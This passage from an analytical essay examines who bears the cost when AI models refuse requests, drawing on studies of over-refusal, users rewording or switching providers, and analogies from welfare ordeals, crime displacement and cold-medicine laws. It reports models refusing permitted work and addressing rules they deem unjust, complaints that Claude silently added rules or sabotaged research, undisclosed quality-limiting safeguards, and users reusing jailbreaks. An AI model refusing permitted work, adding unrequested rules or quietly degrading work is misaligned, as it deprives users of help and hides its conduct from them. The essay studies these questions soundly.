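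The Board sent all its requests from Australia, where those laws don't apply. A Thai exile in Sydney could therefore be refused help that an Australian critic of King Charles would get, even if the models had no information about either of them. The Board used few prompts and could not identify the cause. Still, its results show how a model that doesn't take a user's identity into account can refuse some groups more often because they ask for different things.

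People who want help against an unfair rule may face a similar problem. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) use the title phrase for a model's refusal to help someone break a rule, whether or not the rule is defensible. One of their examples is a housing policy that discriminates by family status. With the help of an AI model, they created 1,290 requests for help evading rules. Some of the rules were sound and included for comparison. In the other cases, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, somebody had applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception.

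The researchers sent the requests to 18 model set-ups, including versions of Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and used GPT-5.4 to classify the answers without telling it which model had written each one. The models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade rules that did not deserve obedience. They addressed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, which means that many refusals came from models that had apparently understood the user's complaint.

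The refusal rate is high partly because of how the researchers designed the requests. They excluded users who wanted help with a complaint or an appeal, and models often recommend those routes, according to *Blind Refusal*, a Philosophy of Computing newsletter article about the research. A model also has only the user's account to go on. A tenant who calls a rule discriminatory may be right, or may be describing a reasonable rule unfairly. The researchers avoided that doubt by choosing cases of obvious injustice. Being more willing to help is not enough on its own. Grok helped much more often than the other models, but it also helped people evade good rules.

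The headline figure of Pattison and colleagues compares rules, so it doesn't show that a tenant gets refused more often than a landlord who makes the same request. But landlords seldom need help evading their own rules. Most people who ask for such help are subject to the rule, and they often have less power than whoever made it. The finding also matters for delegation, because some users would have a strong case for an exception. For example, an adviser with no colleagues and forty tenants facing eviction hearings tomorrow might want an AI system to decide whom to help first. A model could identify her situation as a good reason to delegate and still refuse.

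### Refusals of harmless delegation

None of these studies measures how often AI systems refuse harmless delegation by different types of user. Sharma and colleagues come closest, but they measured what happened in conversations, not who was refused. Their results do suggest who would be affected if a developer made Claude refuse the conversations they rated as risky.

The burden would depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for one of the three problems, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness. Software development accounted for about 40% of all conversations, but its rate was below 1%. Someone who asks what to say to an estranged brother would therefore be much more likely to be refused than a programmer who delegates a day's work.

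Even a filter that made no mistakes would refuse people in distress more often than others, because the potential for harm generally rose with the user's vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 had signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Some people in distress have few others to ask, which makes the help more valuable to them and a refusal harder to get around.

It is less clear that refused users would be worse off. Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to conversations in general, so many would experience a refusal as a loss. But some users who sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, and one cluster of such conversations included the complaint "it wasn't me". A refusal might have benefited these users, and the value *v* they placed on the help at the time would overstate what they lost.

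A rule against handing over decisions about other people, like the one that would stop the benefits manager, would affect a different set of users, including officials, employers, landlords and advisers. Many of their requests would come through business software, which the study of consumer conversations did not cover. Researchers could test whom such a rule burdens by sending current models the same harmless request to take over a decision and varying whether the sender is a volunteer at an advice centre, a small firm or a large agency. They would also need to observe real users, because a small firm and a large agency would probably phrase the request differently.

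## Who can get the same help by rewording or changing provider

A refused user can ask again, reword the request or try another provider. Each option has a different cost, *k*, and chance of success, *s*. Opening a second chatbot in another browser tab takes almost no effort, while moving an office's casework to a new supplier could take months. If most ordinary users have an easy and reliable option, they lose little from refusals, and the 78% share in the worked example is much too high.

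### Asking again

An AI system's answer depends partly on phrasing, as Campbell and colleagues found when they rewrote students' refused requests. People who can tell what triggered a refusal and have the patience to try again will presumably get past more refusals than others.

Some people stop instead of rewording or changing provider. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs of conversations with 15 models to estimate how often a refusal makes the user leave. Because refusals are partly random, Kireyev could compare what users did after a refusal with what they did when the same model answered a nearly identical request. Comparing refused users with all others would be misleading, because people who make risky requests may chat for longer or shorter anyway.

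Some models appeared in two sets of logs, and 13 combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to send another message. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-3.5, users seemed 8.2 points more likely to write again after a refusal, though the margin of error ran from −5.9 to 22.2. Kireyev attributes that estimate to persistent users who retried the refused request.

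However, a user who leaves a conversation may not have given up. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied 275,635 requests for stories in one of the log collections Kireyev used, and matched each revised request with the earlier one it built on. About 94% of the revisions came in a different conversation from the original. Kireyev's method would count some of these people as having left.

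Deshmukh and colleagues also found that after a model refused a sensitive request, the user's next request repeated the same text about one time in six, roughly twice as often as after an answer. A little over a third of these repeats succeeded. The models were versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced. The users had agreed to let researchers publish their chats in return for free access, which may have attracted people with more technical skill than most, or people who wanted to make forbidden requests anonymously.

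Newer models seem to change their answers less often. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models by repeatedly sending them harmless requests they had refused. Depending on the model, only 2% to 15% of the requests ever got an answer.

If repeating a request works 10% of the time and the help is worth $20, trying makes sense only if it costs less than $2. That is six minutes for someone whose time is worth $20 an hour, so most people might as well try. But even if trying were free, an ordinary user would still lose $18 of the $20 on average, so persistence alone helps them very little.

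Some determined users prepare before they meet a refusal. Deshmukh and colleagues looked at series of related requests that contained a jailbreak, and in 83% of them the first jailbreak came at the start. These users had already incurred *k* and could use the same wording again. Deshmukh and colleagues also found near-identical requests coming from different internet addresses. People may have copied some of them from a forum, though a simpler explanation is that one person used several networks. If copying is common, a user without much skill can benefit from someone else's skill.

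A rule against delegation may take even less skill to get around, because the benefits manager needs no technical knowledge to ask for "recommendations" instead of decisions. If the system honestly explained its refusal, she would also learn what to change in her request.

### One set of requests, nineteen models

Changing provider works only if providers refuse different requests, and in biology they do. In May 2026, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026, *RefusalBench*) sent 19 models the same 141 requests for help with designing or analysing proteins on a computer, repeating each request five times per model. The requests came in sets of three that kept the task the same but changed the target from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous germ, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.1% of the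 time and Kimi K2.6 94.6%.

The requests about harmless human proteins most clearly show what legitimate users face. Kimi refused 91.5% of these, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models each refused about a third. The remaining 13 models each refused 6% or less.

If Opus 4.7 refuses a biologist's harmless request, she can take it to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 3.8% of such requests. Even if Opus had also refused every request that Gemini refused, Gemini would still have accepted about 95% of the requests Opus refused. So *s* is at least 0.95 for her, compared with perhaps 0.1 if she asks Opus again.

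Rewording would probably have helped her less. Weidener and colleagues tested four versions of the general instructions that accompany each request, using 36 of the requests on five models. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals also gave the same kind of reason, which suggests that a filter applied a fixed policy. The researchers therefore treat their results as describing Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, rather than the model alone.

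Weidener and colleagues found that a model's provider predicted refusals far better than the provider's location did, although they compared only Anthropic with all other providers. After allowing for the task and the level of risk, the *odds* of a refusal (the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of no refusal) were about 21 times as high with Anthropic. If other providers refused a request 10% of the time, Anthropic would refuse it about 70% of the time. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 18 models, four of them Anthropic's, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 78. They found no similar pattern among the other companies.

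They also found no clear difference between American and Asian models, but their test could easily have missed a moderate one. The American models fell into two groups with very different refusal rates, and there was only one European model. The results show that an American user doesn't need a foreign provider to get help, since Google's and Amazon's models rarely refused harmless requests. If a law made every American provider refuse as often as Opus 4.7, she could still use DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model that refused none of the harmless requests.

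A user can sometimes get help by switching to another model from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini refused 4.3% of the harmless requests, while the larger GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. But a smaller model may give a less useful answer, and an answer that counts as help may be incomplete. For the riskiest proteins, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused or deflected 17% of requests but gave only partial help with another 64%.

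The formula for the burden can allow for this. If the replacement answer is worth a fraction *q* of the original, the expected loss from trying a way round becomes

*k* + (1 − *sq*)*v*

Suppose an AI refuses to give a user help worth $20 to her, and she can try a workaround that costs $1 and succeeds 95% of the time. If the replacement is just as good, she loses $2 on average. If it is only half as good, she loses $11.50 on average, which is less than the $20 she would lose by giving up but still more than half of it.

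Some providers can refuse dangerous requests without sending many innocent users elsewhere. Grok 4.20 refused 3% of requests about harmless proteins and 82% of requests about the riskiest proteins. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both refused all of the riskiest requests in the test, but Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of the harmless ones, which gave legitimate users more reason to leave.

A person with harmful intentions could also change provider. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 further requests plainly meant to cause harm. Eight of the 19 models refused them at least 95% of the time, but three refused only once in 75 attempts. A determined person needs only one willing provider, so a rule that covers most models offers little protection if a capable one remains outside it.

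### Web apps and programming interfaces

Most users type their requests into a web app. Developers can also use an *API*, or application programming interface, which lets their own software send requests to a model. If a company restricts its web app more tightly than its API, people who can program have a way around the extra restrictions that other users lack.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, looked for such a difference in October 2025. They sent Gemini and ChatGPT 100 sensitive questions and statements, on subjects such as religion, politics and crime, through both routes. They compared how restricted the answers from each route were, counting warnings and evasive wording as well as refusals.

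The researchers concluded that the web apps were consistently stricter than the APIs, but the size of the gap depended heavily on who judged it. GPT-4o rated the web app stricter for 18 of the 100 statements for both Gemini and ChatGPT, and the API stricter for 9 with Gemini and 13 with ChatGPT. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated ChatGPT's web app stricter for 78 statements and its API stricter for 5. Two of the researchers compared the same answers and found much less difference. They judged Gemini's web app stricter for 6 statements and its API stricter for 4, and ChatGPT's web app stricter for 3 and its API stricter for 1. A separate program that classified each answer on its own found Gemini's API stricter than its web app.

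Gaps as small as those the researchers saw could easily be due to chance. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 refused more harmless requests with the claude.ai instructions than without them, which fits the paper's conclusion, but that gap is small too. Lipphardt and colleagues are right that an undisclosed difference would favour people with technical skill and money, but their evidence for a large one is weak. Changing company makes a much bigger difference in the biology results.

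### Who already uses a second assistant

How hard it is for an ordinary user to change provider depends largely on whether she already uses another one. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% named different main assistants for at least two kinds of task. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, recruited people through Prolific, an online panel. Zou adjusted the results to match the age and education of American AI users, but people who join online panels may still be unusually willing to try new software.

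The 43% figure probably understates how many people could switch after a refusal, because someone who prefers ChatGPT for everything may still have Gemini on her phone. In the previous month, 85.7% of users had used ChatGPT and 77.4% had used Gemini. Those shares add up to 163%, so at least 63% of users must have used both.

Access to a second assistant weakens the claim that ordinary users are stuck. If 63% of the 900 ordinary users in the worked example can get the same help from another assistant for $1, or three minutes of their time, instead of $30, those 567 users lose $567 in total. The other 333 lose $6,660. The total loss for ordinary users then falls from $18,000 to about $7,200, and their share of the whole burden falls from 78% to 59%. The number of decisions that the refusals stop users from delegating also falls, from 900 to 333.

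Over 90% of the ordinary users' remaining loss falls on the 333 people without a second assistant. Age does not seem to be the main difference between them and other users. In Zou's survey, users aged 18 to 24 named an average of 1.5 main assistants across their tasks, those aged 25 to 44 named 1.6, and those over 65 named 1.4, although the oldest group had only 72 people.

How much people use AI may matter more. PYMNTS's *Consumers Stop Sampling AI and Start Relying on It* (2026) reports a survey of 2,439 American adults in December 2025 and early January 2026. About 10% were "power users", who used AI for 27 or more tasks a month, 27% were mainstream users, with about eight tasks, and 10% were light users, with about two. Power users were nearly twice as likely as mainstream users to use Gemini, and more than twice as likely as light users. PYMNTS concludes that power users try several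 tools, while mainstream and light users, who make up nearly four-fifths of AI users, tend to settle on one they know.

In the PYMNTS survey, 83% of users had tried ChatGPT at least once and 48% had tried Gemini, so at least 31% had tried both, half of Zou's minimum. If 31% of ordinary users could switch for $1, ordinary users would bear 72% of the burden in the example. The true overlap could be higher in both surveys, and habits may have changed in the six months between them.

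A light user has less to lose from refusals because she makes fewer requests. But she also has less reason to learn a second tool, since it would help her with only a few tasks.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found a much higher figure. Of its 170 participants, 82.4% had used two or more AI models in the past six months, and more than half had used at least three. But the study recruited mainly through technology forums and professional networks. About 80% of participants used AI daily and 28% were software developers, so the result fits the PYMNTS finding about heavy users but provides little evidence about light users.

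Refusals bother some of these heavy users. When Awan and colleagues asked for the most frustrating limitation of AI models, 26 of 170 answers concerned censorship or excessive refusals, second only to false information. The 26 people who rated Grok gave its content policy as their strongest reason for choosing it, so at least a few people apparently pick a provider partly to avoid refusals.

None of these surveys asked what people did after a particular refusal. A user may have Gemini on her phone and still not try it, perhaps because she takes ChatGPT's refusal to mean that no AI system will help. The calculations above assume that everyone with a second assistant thinks to use it, so they make switching look easier than it is.

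They also leave out privacy. Zou asked people to choose between imaginary subscriptions with different prices and privacy rules. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations, rising to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. These are hypothetical monthly payments, not the cost of moving a single request. Still, someone whose question involves her medical history could easily mind sharing it with a second company more than losing three minutes.

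People may be unable to switch assistants at work. In Zou's survey, an employer or school provided 72% of paid subscriptions to Microsoft's Copilot. An employee with only one approved assistant may have no right to copy clients' records into another. The benefits manager and the tenants' adviser would both be handling other people's information. The surveys are therefore more reassuring about people who want help with their own affairs than about many of the people a rule against delegation would affect.

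### A developer who automated the switch

A skilled user can automate switching providers. In *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (2026), a Gizmodo article, Pearl reports that the developer Pietro Schirano built a tool that sends work from Claude to one of two other models, Astra or Neon. Schirano, whose LinkedIn profile lists past contract work for Anthropic, complained that Claude tried to sabotage machine learning research. Once the tool was running, each switch would have taken almost no effort.

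Schirano complained about poor work rather than outright refusals, and Anthropic disputes the charge. Spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus said the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when people use its models, though it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. Arbus later suggested that some complaints were about "overcaution", in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it made for itself during a long task.

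When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately included safeguards that made the model less effective at certain tasks, without telling the user or passing the work to another model. AI researchers objected angrily, and Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

A hidden restriction can be harder on an ordinary user than a refusal, because the user has to notice that the answer is poor before knowing to look elsewhere. Pearl describes another complaint, from Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company and wanted to filter people by race and estimated IQ. Kozloski said that Claude appeared to accept the work but silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences, and that this came to light only when somebody examined what it had done. Many people would be glad that Claude resisted this request, but users with expertise or staff are better able to find such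 changes, and for everyone else the difficulty of finding them adds to *k*.

Organisations that automate their work have a particular reason to arrange a second model in advance. Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal in a chain of automated steps can stop the whole process. A ten-step job with an independent 5% chance of refusal at each step will fail about 40% of the time. Sending refused steps to another company's model would allow most of the jobs that otherwise fail to finish. The organisation could build its own tool to do this, as Schirano did, or pay one of the aggregators that already offer fallback models.

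### What refusals cost the provider

Users who can leave put pressure on a provider to refuse less, and there is some evidence that users dislike refusals. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Normal answers won 36% of the time, with many of the rest ending in ties. Refusals on ethical grounds won only 8% of the time, or 4% when the other model gave a normal answer. Refusals in which the model said it lacked the ability or information to answer won 16% of the time.

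Users also minded ethical refusals less when the request was plainly risky. These refusals won 11% of the time when an automated moderation tool had flagged the request and 7% when it hadn't. The tool flagged only 30% of the requests that led to ethical refusals. A rule against delegation would mostly block requests that no such tool would flag, like the benefits manager's, so users might judge it especially harshly. Longer refusals, and those that responded more closely to the request, won somewhat more often.

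Chatbot Arena probably exaggerates the risk of losing customers. Voters there see another model's answer without any effort, so for them *k* is effectively zero, while most refused users see no alternative. The voters also tend to be enthusiasts, and the models in the study are now old. A bad vote doesn't mean anyone cancelled a subscription. But a provider that adopted a strict rule while its rivals did not would have good reason to worry, especially about customers who can compare models as easily as the voters can.

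Strict rules at one company can help another compete. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used votes from the same website, now called LMArena, to model which kinds of request people make and which AI models they prefer. Proprietary models, which companies keep under their own control, gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source models, but they also refused more often. Those refusals gave weaker open-source models a chance to win users who had risky requests.

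If every model had to follow the same refusal policy, open-source models would lose that advantage. Kireyev and Vitorino find that proprietary models could then gain share, making the market more concentrated. In the worked example, full coverage stopped every delegation and made the organisations bear most of the cost. But a uniform rule might also make people more dependent on a few large AI companies, which is a reason against the rule for anyone who supports it because they fear that people are losing influence.

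The effect could be larger or smaller for delegation than for the risky requests that Kireyev and Vitorino studied, depending on how much business a provider could win by accepting what others refuse. In the worked example, the 100 organisations want to delegate 100,000 of the 100,900 decisions, so a provider that stayed outside the rule could win nearly all the work by attracting those 100 customers. They would also be the customers best able to find that provider.

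## Whether small obstacles stop determined people

The worked example assumes every organisation with $500 at stake will pay $50 to get around a refusal. Real organisations might put the job off, fail to find a workaround or decide one isn't worth the trouble. If many did, refusals would keep more decisions with people than the example suggests, and ordinary users would bear a smaller share of the cost. Researchers have measured how people respond to small obstacles in other fields, including welfare and crime.

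### Hassles that sort people by need

Welfare agencies often make applicants queue, travel or fill in long forms. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, call such a hassle an *ordeal*, meaning a pure burden that someone has to bear to qualify for a benefit. They argue that ordeals can be useful because they sort people by need. Suppose that a benefit is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one person and 10 to another, and that claiming it takes 11 units from either of them. The first person would gain 89 units by claiming and the second would lose 1, so only the first claims, and the agency doesn't have to find out who needs the benefit more.

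A restriction can even help the people it inconveniences. In another of their examples, a government taxes a high earner to support a low earner, but can't tell who is capable of earning more. If it pays more than 1.25, the high earner does better by working less and claiming the money too. Limiting claimants' earnings to 3.6, below what the low earner would choose to earn, makes claiming much less attractive to the high earner. The government can then raise the payment to 1.575, which leaves the low earner slightly better off despite the limit.

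An obstacle can separate impostors from the people a programme is for only if it burdens the impostors much more. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that any real restriction will let some impostors through and shut out some people who should qualify.

In the worked example, refusals sort people the wrong way round, letting through the delegations worth least to the people making them. An ordeal that cost $1 for every decision would let through an ordinary user with $20 at stake and stop an organisation with 50 cents at stake. But an organisation can get around refusals by paying for a workaround once, rather than for every decision.

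Welfare agencies want persistent applicants to succeed, because persistence suggests need, but a rule against delegating decisions to an AI is supposed to stop people however much they want the help. Even an obstacle that perfectly screened out users with little to gain would let through the organisations with the most decisions to hand over.

### A queue in Indonesia

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Targeting*, worked with the Indonesian government to test a small obstacle to receiving aid. The programme paid poor families about $130 a year for six years and aimed to reach roughly the poorest 5% of the population in the study. In 200 randomly chosen villages, families had to travel up to a few kilometres and queue for a test of their assets, and could lose half a day's work doing so. In another 200 villages, officials drew up a list of likely families, visited them at home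 and enrolled those who passed the same test.

Having to apply put off richer families much more than poorer ones. Near the bottom of the range of household spending, 61% of families applied, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% near the top. Among the poorest 5%, 16% of families received the money in villages that required applications, compared with 7% in villages that used the officials' list. Among the richer half, who should have received nothing, 1% received it in the villages with applications and 2.5% in the others. Requiring applications therefore targeted the money better than the officials' list did, although most of the poorest families still received nothing.

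The effort of applying explains only part of this. Richer families stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the asset test, so even a small effort seemed wasted. When Alatas and colleagues moved the registration site from about 0.3 to 1.8 kilometres away, fewer families applied. The researchers found no sign that the mix of rich and poor applicants changed, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

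A refusal could likewise deter a determined user who expects every workaround to fail, even if trying one would take little effort. But this deterrence depends partly on people not knowing the rules too well. Alatas and colleagues point out that richer families who understood exactly how the asset test worked would apply when they knew they could pass it. A person with one request has to guess whether a workaround will succeed, whereas an organisation can test it on a few cases before relying on it for thousands.

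### Closed benefit offices in the United States

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found that a similar obstacle put off the wrong people. They studied what happened when the Social Security Administration, which runs federal disability benefits, closed 118 local offices. Staff there helped people apply but didn't judge whether they were disabled enough to qualify. The study compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later.

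Applications fell by 10% after a closure, and the number of people who went on to receive benefits fell by 16%, so the closures disproportionately deterred people who would have qualified. Applications fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. They fell by 11% among people who had earned under $5,000 a year and by 4% among those who had earned over $25,000.

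The obstacle looks small compared with the benefits at stake. The nearest open office was about ten minutes further by car, or 37 minutes by public transport, and people waited about five minutes longer there. Applicants who gave up behaved as though their time were worth $100 an hour. Driving distance accounted for only 4% of the fall in applications, crowding at the remaining offices for 54%, and other difficulties of switching offices for the rest. Some people found other ways to apply. Online applications rose by about 14%, and the number of applicants with a representative rose by more than a quarter, though from a low base.

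If people dislike switching AI assistants as much as disability applicants dislike the claims process, earlier estimates of *k*, the burden formula's term for the cost of trying a way round a refusal, are too low. The calculation for users who already have a second assistant used $1 for three minutes of their time. At $100 an hour it would be $5, which would raise the ordinary users' share of the burden from 59% to 66%. That hourly rate is probably too high for most AI users, since a disability claim involves medical records and long forms, and many applicants are ill.

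The Indonesian and American results differ partly because the obstacles were of different kinds. Queuing takes time, which is usually worth more to people with higher wages, while a complicated form is hardest for people with little education. Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's model can give the opposite result, with the ordeal shutting out the people it should let in, if the ordeal takes mental effort instead of time. Getting past an AI's refusal often takes understanding, such as working out what triggered it or knowing that another model might comply. This is likely to be hardest for the same kinds of people who had trouble with the disability forms.

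Who counts as "the wrong people" also depends on the purpose of the rule. Deshpande and Li estimate that, by the government's standard for disability, the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. If only the most severely disabled people deserved help, the closures would have done more good than harm, because nearly all of them still applied. Supporters of refusals similarly have to decide whether the rule should protect as many human decisions as possible or only the most important ones.

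### Whether blocked offenders go elsewhere

People who block a crime in one place often worry that the offender will commit it somewhere else. Criminologists call this *displacement*, a term that also covers switching to another time, target or method. When an AI refuses a user's request, changing provider is a bit like moving to another place, and rewording the request is a change of method.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit, such as better locks or lighting. Researchers had checked more than 500 times for displacement, in which crime moves elsewhere, and found signs of it in 26% of those checks. In 27%, they found the reverse, a *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime also falls among places or targets that the measure didn't protect. When crime did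 move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction.

One reason small obstacles can work is that many offenders aren't very committed. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes a street prostitution market in London that was subject to street closures and intensive policing. Researchers found little evidence that the women had moved to other areas. Many had taken up the work because it was an easy way to make money, and they gave it up when it became harder and riskier. According to the guide, career criminals are likely to be more willing to look for new opportunities and learn new skills, but even they need time to do so.

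These figures probably miss some displacement. An offender who moves to a different police district or takes up internet fraud may not appear in the data. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that many of the evaluations had weak designs and that the percentages are only a general guide. The evidence is especially thin on changes of method, the kind of displacement most like rewording a refused request. Researchers checked for it 49 times, compared with 272 times for moves to another place.

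People refused by one AI should be able to take their task elsewhere more easily than offenders can move their crimes. Offenders tend to stay near places they know, and crime is more likely to move when there is another good target nearby. Someone who already uses two AI assistants knows the second one and can reach it in a few clicks. Switching is also usually legal, whereas a burglar who tries an unfamiliar street takes a new risk of arrest.

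On the other hand, a refused organisation can often use its own staff instead. The benefits manager already has officers who can decide the appeals, so she may give up more readily than someone who depends on the proceeds of theft. Refusals could also produce a diffusion of benefits if a refusal by one AI persuades people that others will refuse. That would leave more decisions to people, but mostly by discouraging users who don't know that providers differ.

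### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

Restrictions on cold medicine are a closer match, because they inconvenience many innocent people to hinder a few. Some cold medicines contain pseudoephedrine, which people can also use to make methamphetamine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states passed laws restricting the sale of these medicines. The laws commonly limited how much each person could buy, made shops keep the medicine out of customers' reach and required buyers to show identification. Many also required shops to keep a log of buyers.

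In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) used the laws' different dates to separate their effects from national trends. They estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. The estimate is based on laboratories that the authorities discovered, and the real fall could have been larger because police sometimes used the sales logs to find suspects.

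The laws stopped many small producers, but people seem to have gone on using the drug as before. Dobkin and colleagues found no clear change in positive drug tests among employees or hospital patients, in the drug's price, or in arrests for selling or possessing drugs of its type. They attribute this to supplies from elsewhere, especially Mexico, replacing what the local laboratories had made.

The remaining producers also adapted. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* describes a US government study that found laboratory incidents fell steeply in the mid-2000s and then began to rise again. The rise was partly due to "smurfing", in which several people each buy a small legal amount and pool it. An organisation could similarly split a large delegation into requests that each look minor.

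The restrictions took up ordinary buyers' time and inconvenienced them, but Dobkin and colleagues had no estimate of how much. If asking at the counter takes five extra minutes, someone whose time is worth $20 an hour loses about $1.70 per purchase. Some states went further and required a prescription, and a visit to the doctor could easily cost a buyer more than the medicine is worth to her. In *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs of Methamphetamine?*, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2014) note critics' argument that the burden on people with colds may cancel out some of the benefit.

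Reducing the number of drug laboratories was worthwhile even though drug use didn't fall, because laboratories produce toxic waste. There is no similar gain when an appeals office takes its files to a different AI provider, because the same number of claimants get a decision from a machine.

### Determination is a matter of degree

Most people fall somewhere between giving up at once and overcoming anything, although the term "determined actors" can suggest that everyone does one or the other. An extra obstacle changes the behaviour of people for whom trying was only just worthwhile. It makes no difference to someone who was going to give up anyway, or to someone who would have put in ten times as much effort to get past it.

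In both the disability and the methamphetamine studies, the largest effects were in the middle groups. After an office closed, applications fell by 34% among people with moderately severe conditions, whose claims succeeded only on appeal, and by 3.3% among people with the most severe conditions. The laws on cold medicine cut the number of laboratories that could make two to eight ounces at a time by 54%, compared with 32% for smaller ones and an uncertain 22% for larger ones. But neither severity nor size directly measures determination. Applications fell by only 4.8% among people whose claims never succeeded, who might be expected to be the easiest to put off.

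In the worked example, all 100 organisations had the same amount to gain. Suppose instead that they fall into five groups of 20, which differ in how many decisions they want to delegate. Each decision is still worth 50 cents, and a workaround still costs $50.

| Decisions per organisation | Value of the AI's help | Workaround cost per decision | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10 | $2.50 | Gives up |
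| 60 | $30 | 83 cents | Gives up |
| 200 | $100 | 25 cents | Pays |
| 1,000 | $500 | 5 cents | Pays |
| 5,000 | $2,500 | 1 cent | Pays |

The obstacle now stops 40 of the 100 organisations, but those 40 wanted to delegate only 1,600 of the 125,600 decisions, or 1.3%. If the workaround cost $600, the obstacle would stop 80 organisations and 20% of the decisions. The 20 largest organisations would still delegate the other 100,000.

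Crime prevention faces less of this problem. A lock that stops a casual thief prevents a theft, and a professional thief usually still has to break into one building at a time. Software can repeat a successful request thousands of times at almost no extra cost. Developers could reduce this advantage by making refusals harder to get around a second time, for instance by changing their filters often enough that organisations must keep finding new workarounds. But the advice ordinary users get from friends or forums would also soon stop working.

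### What a delay is worth

An obstacle that doesn't stop an organisation may still slow it down. Suppose each of the 100 organisations in the original example wants to delegate its 1,000 decisions evenly over a year, and needs three months to find, test and approve a workaround. People then make 25,000 decisions that the organisations would otherwise have delegated. Together with the 900 from ordinary users, that is 26% of the total, up from 0.9% in the original. Each organisation loses $125 worth of help while it waits and pays $50 for the workaround, so the ordinary users' share of the cost falls from 78% to 51%.

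The effect fades if the workaround keeps working. Suppose everyone wants to delegate the same number of decisions the following year. The organisations continue without further delay or expense, while ordinary users lose another $18,000. Over the two years, ordinary users bear 67% of the cost, and people keep 13% of the decisions.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with it. Officers who still decide appeals keep their skills, which makes it easier for an agency to change its mind about delegating them. A legislature might use the time to pass a law that covers every provider. This fits the view of Kulveit and colleagues that limits on AI influence are mostly stopgaps. But if nobody acts, claimants wait longer for their decisions and the office delegates the decisions anyway.

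Competition could also give organisations more reason to get past the obstacle. A firm that keeps its decisions with people may lose business to rivals that delegate theirs to AI, whereas a shoplifter who gives up doesn't fall behind other shoplifters. Suppose an organisation has 60 decisions, and delegating each is worth 50 cents. It would have $30 at stake and would give up at a $50 obstacle. If pressure from rivals doubled the value of delegating to $1 per decision, it would have $60 at stake and would pay the $50.

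## How caps and prices would spread the cost

A government that wants people to make more decisions themselves could charge a fee for each decision they delegate, or limit how many anyone may delegate. In the worked example, each of the 900 ordinary users wants to delegate one decision and gains $20 by doing so, while each of the 100 organisations wants to delegate 1,000 decisions and gains 50 cents on each. Both groups would fare very differently under these rules than under refusals.

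### A 60-cent fee and a limit of ten

Suppose every provider has to collect 60 cents per decision, and nobody can get around the fee. Ordinary users pay it and each keep $20 worth of help, so together they lose $540. Each organisation would owe $600 for help worth $500, so it goes back to using its staff, and the 100 organisations together lose $50,000. The fee ends 99% of delegations, and ordinary users bear 1% of the cost. If every provider refused instead, and nobody could get around the refusals, all delegations would end, but ordinary users would lose $18,000.

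Organisations would owe the fee on every decision, so it would stop organisations of any size if each decision were worth only 50 cents to them.

If each decision were worth $2 to an organisation, it would pay $600 to keep $2,000 worth of help, so the fee would not deter it. The government could raise the fee above $2 without driving away ordinary users, who would pay up to $20. But if each decision were worth $25 to the organisations, any fee high enough to stop them would also drive away ordinary users.

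A cap of ten delegated decisions per account would cost ordinary users nothing, since they have only one decision each. Each organisation could delegate ten decisions and would lose $495 by not delegating the other 990, so the cap would end 98% of delegations. The government would need to know how many decisions ordinary users want to delegate, but not what a decision is worth to anyone. An adviser with forty tenants facing eviction hearings would reach the cap after ten of them.

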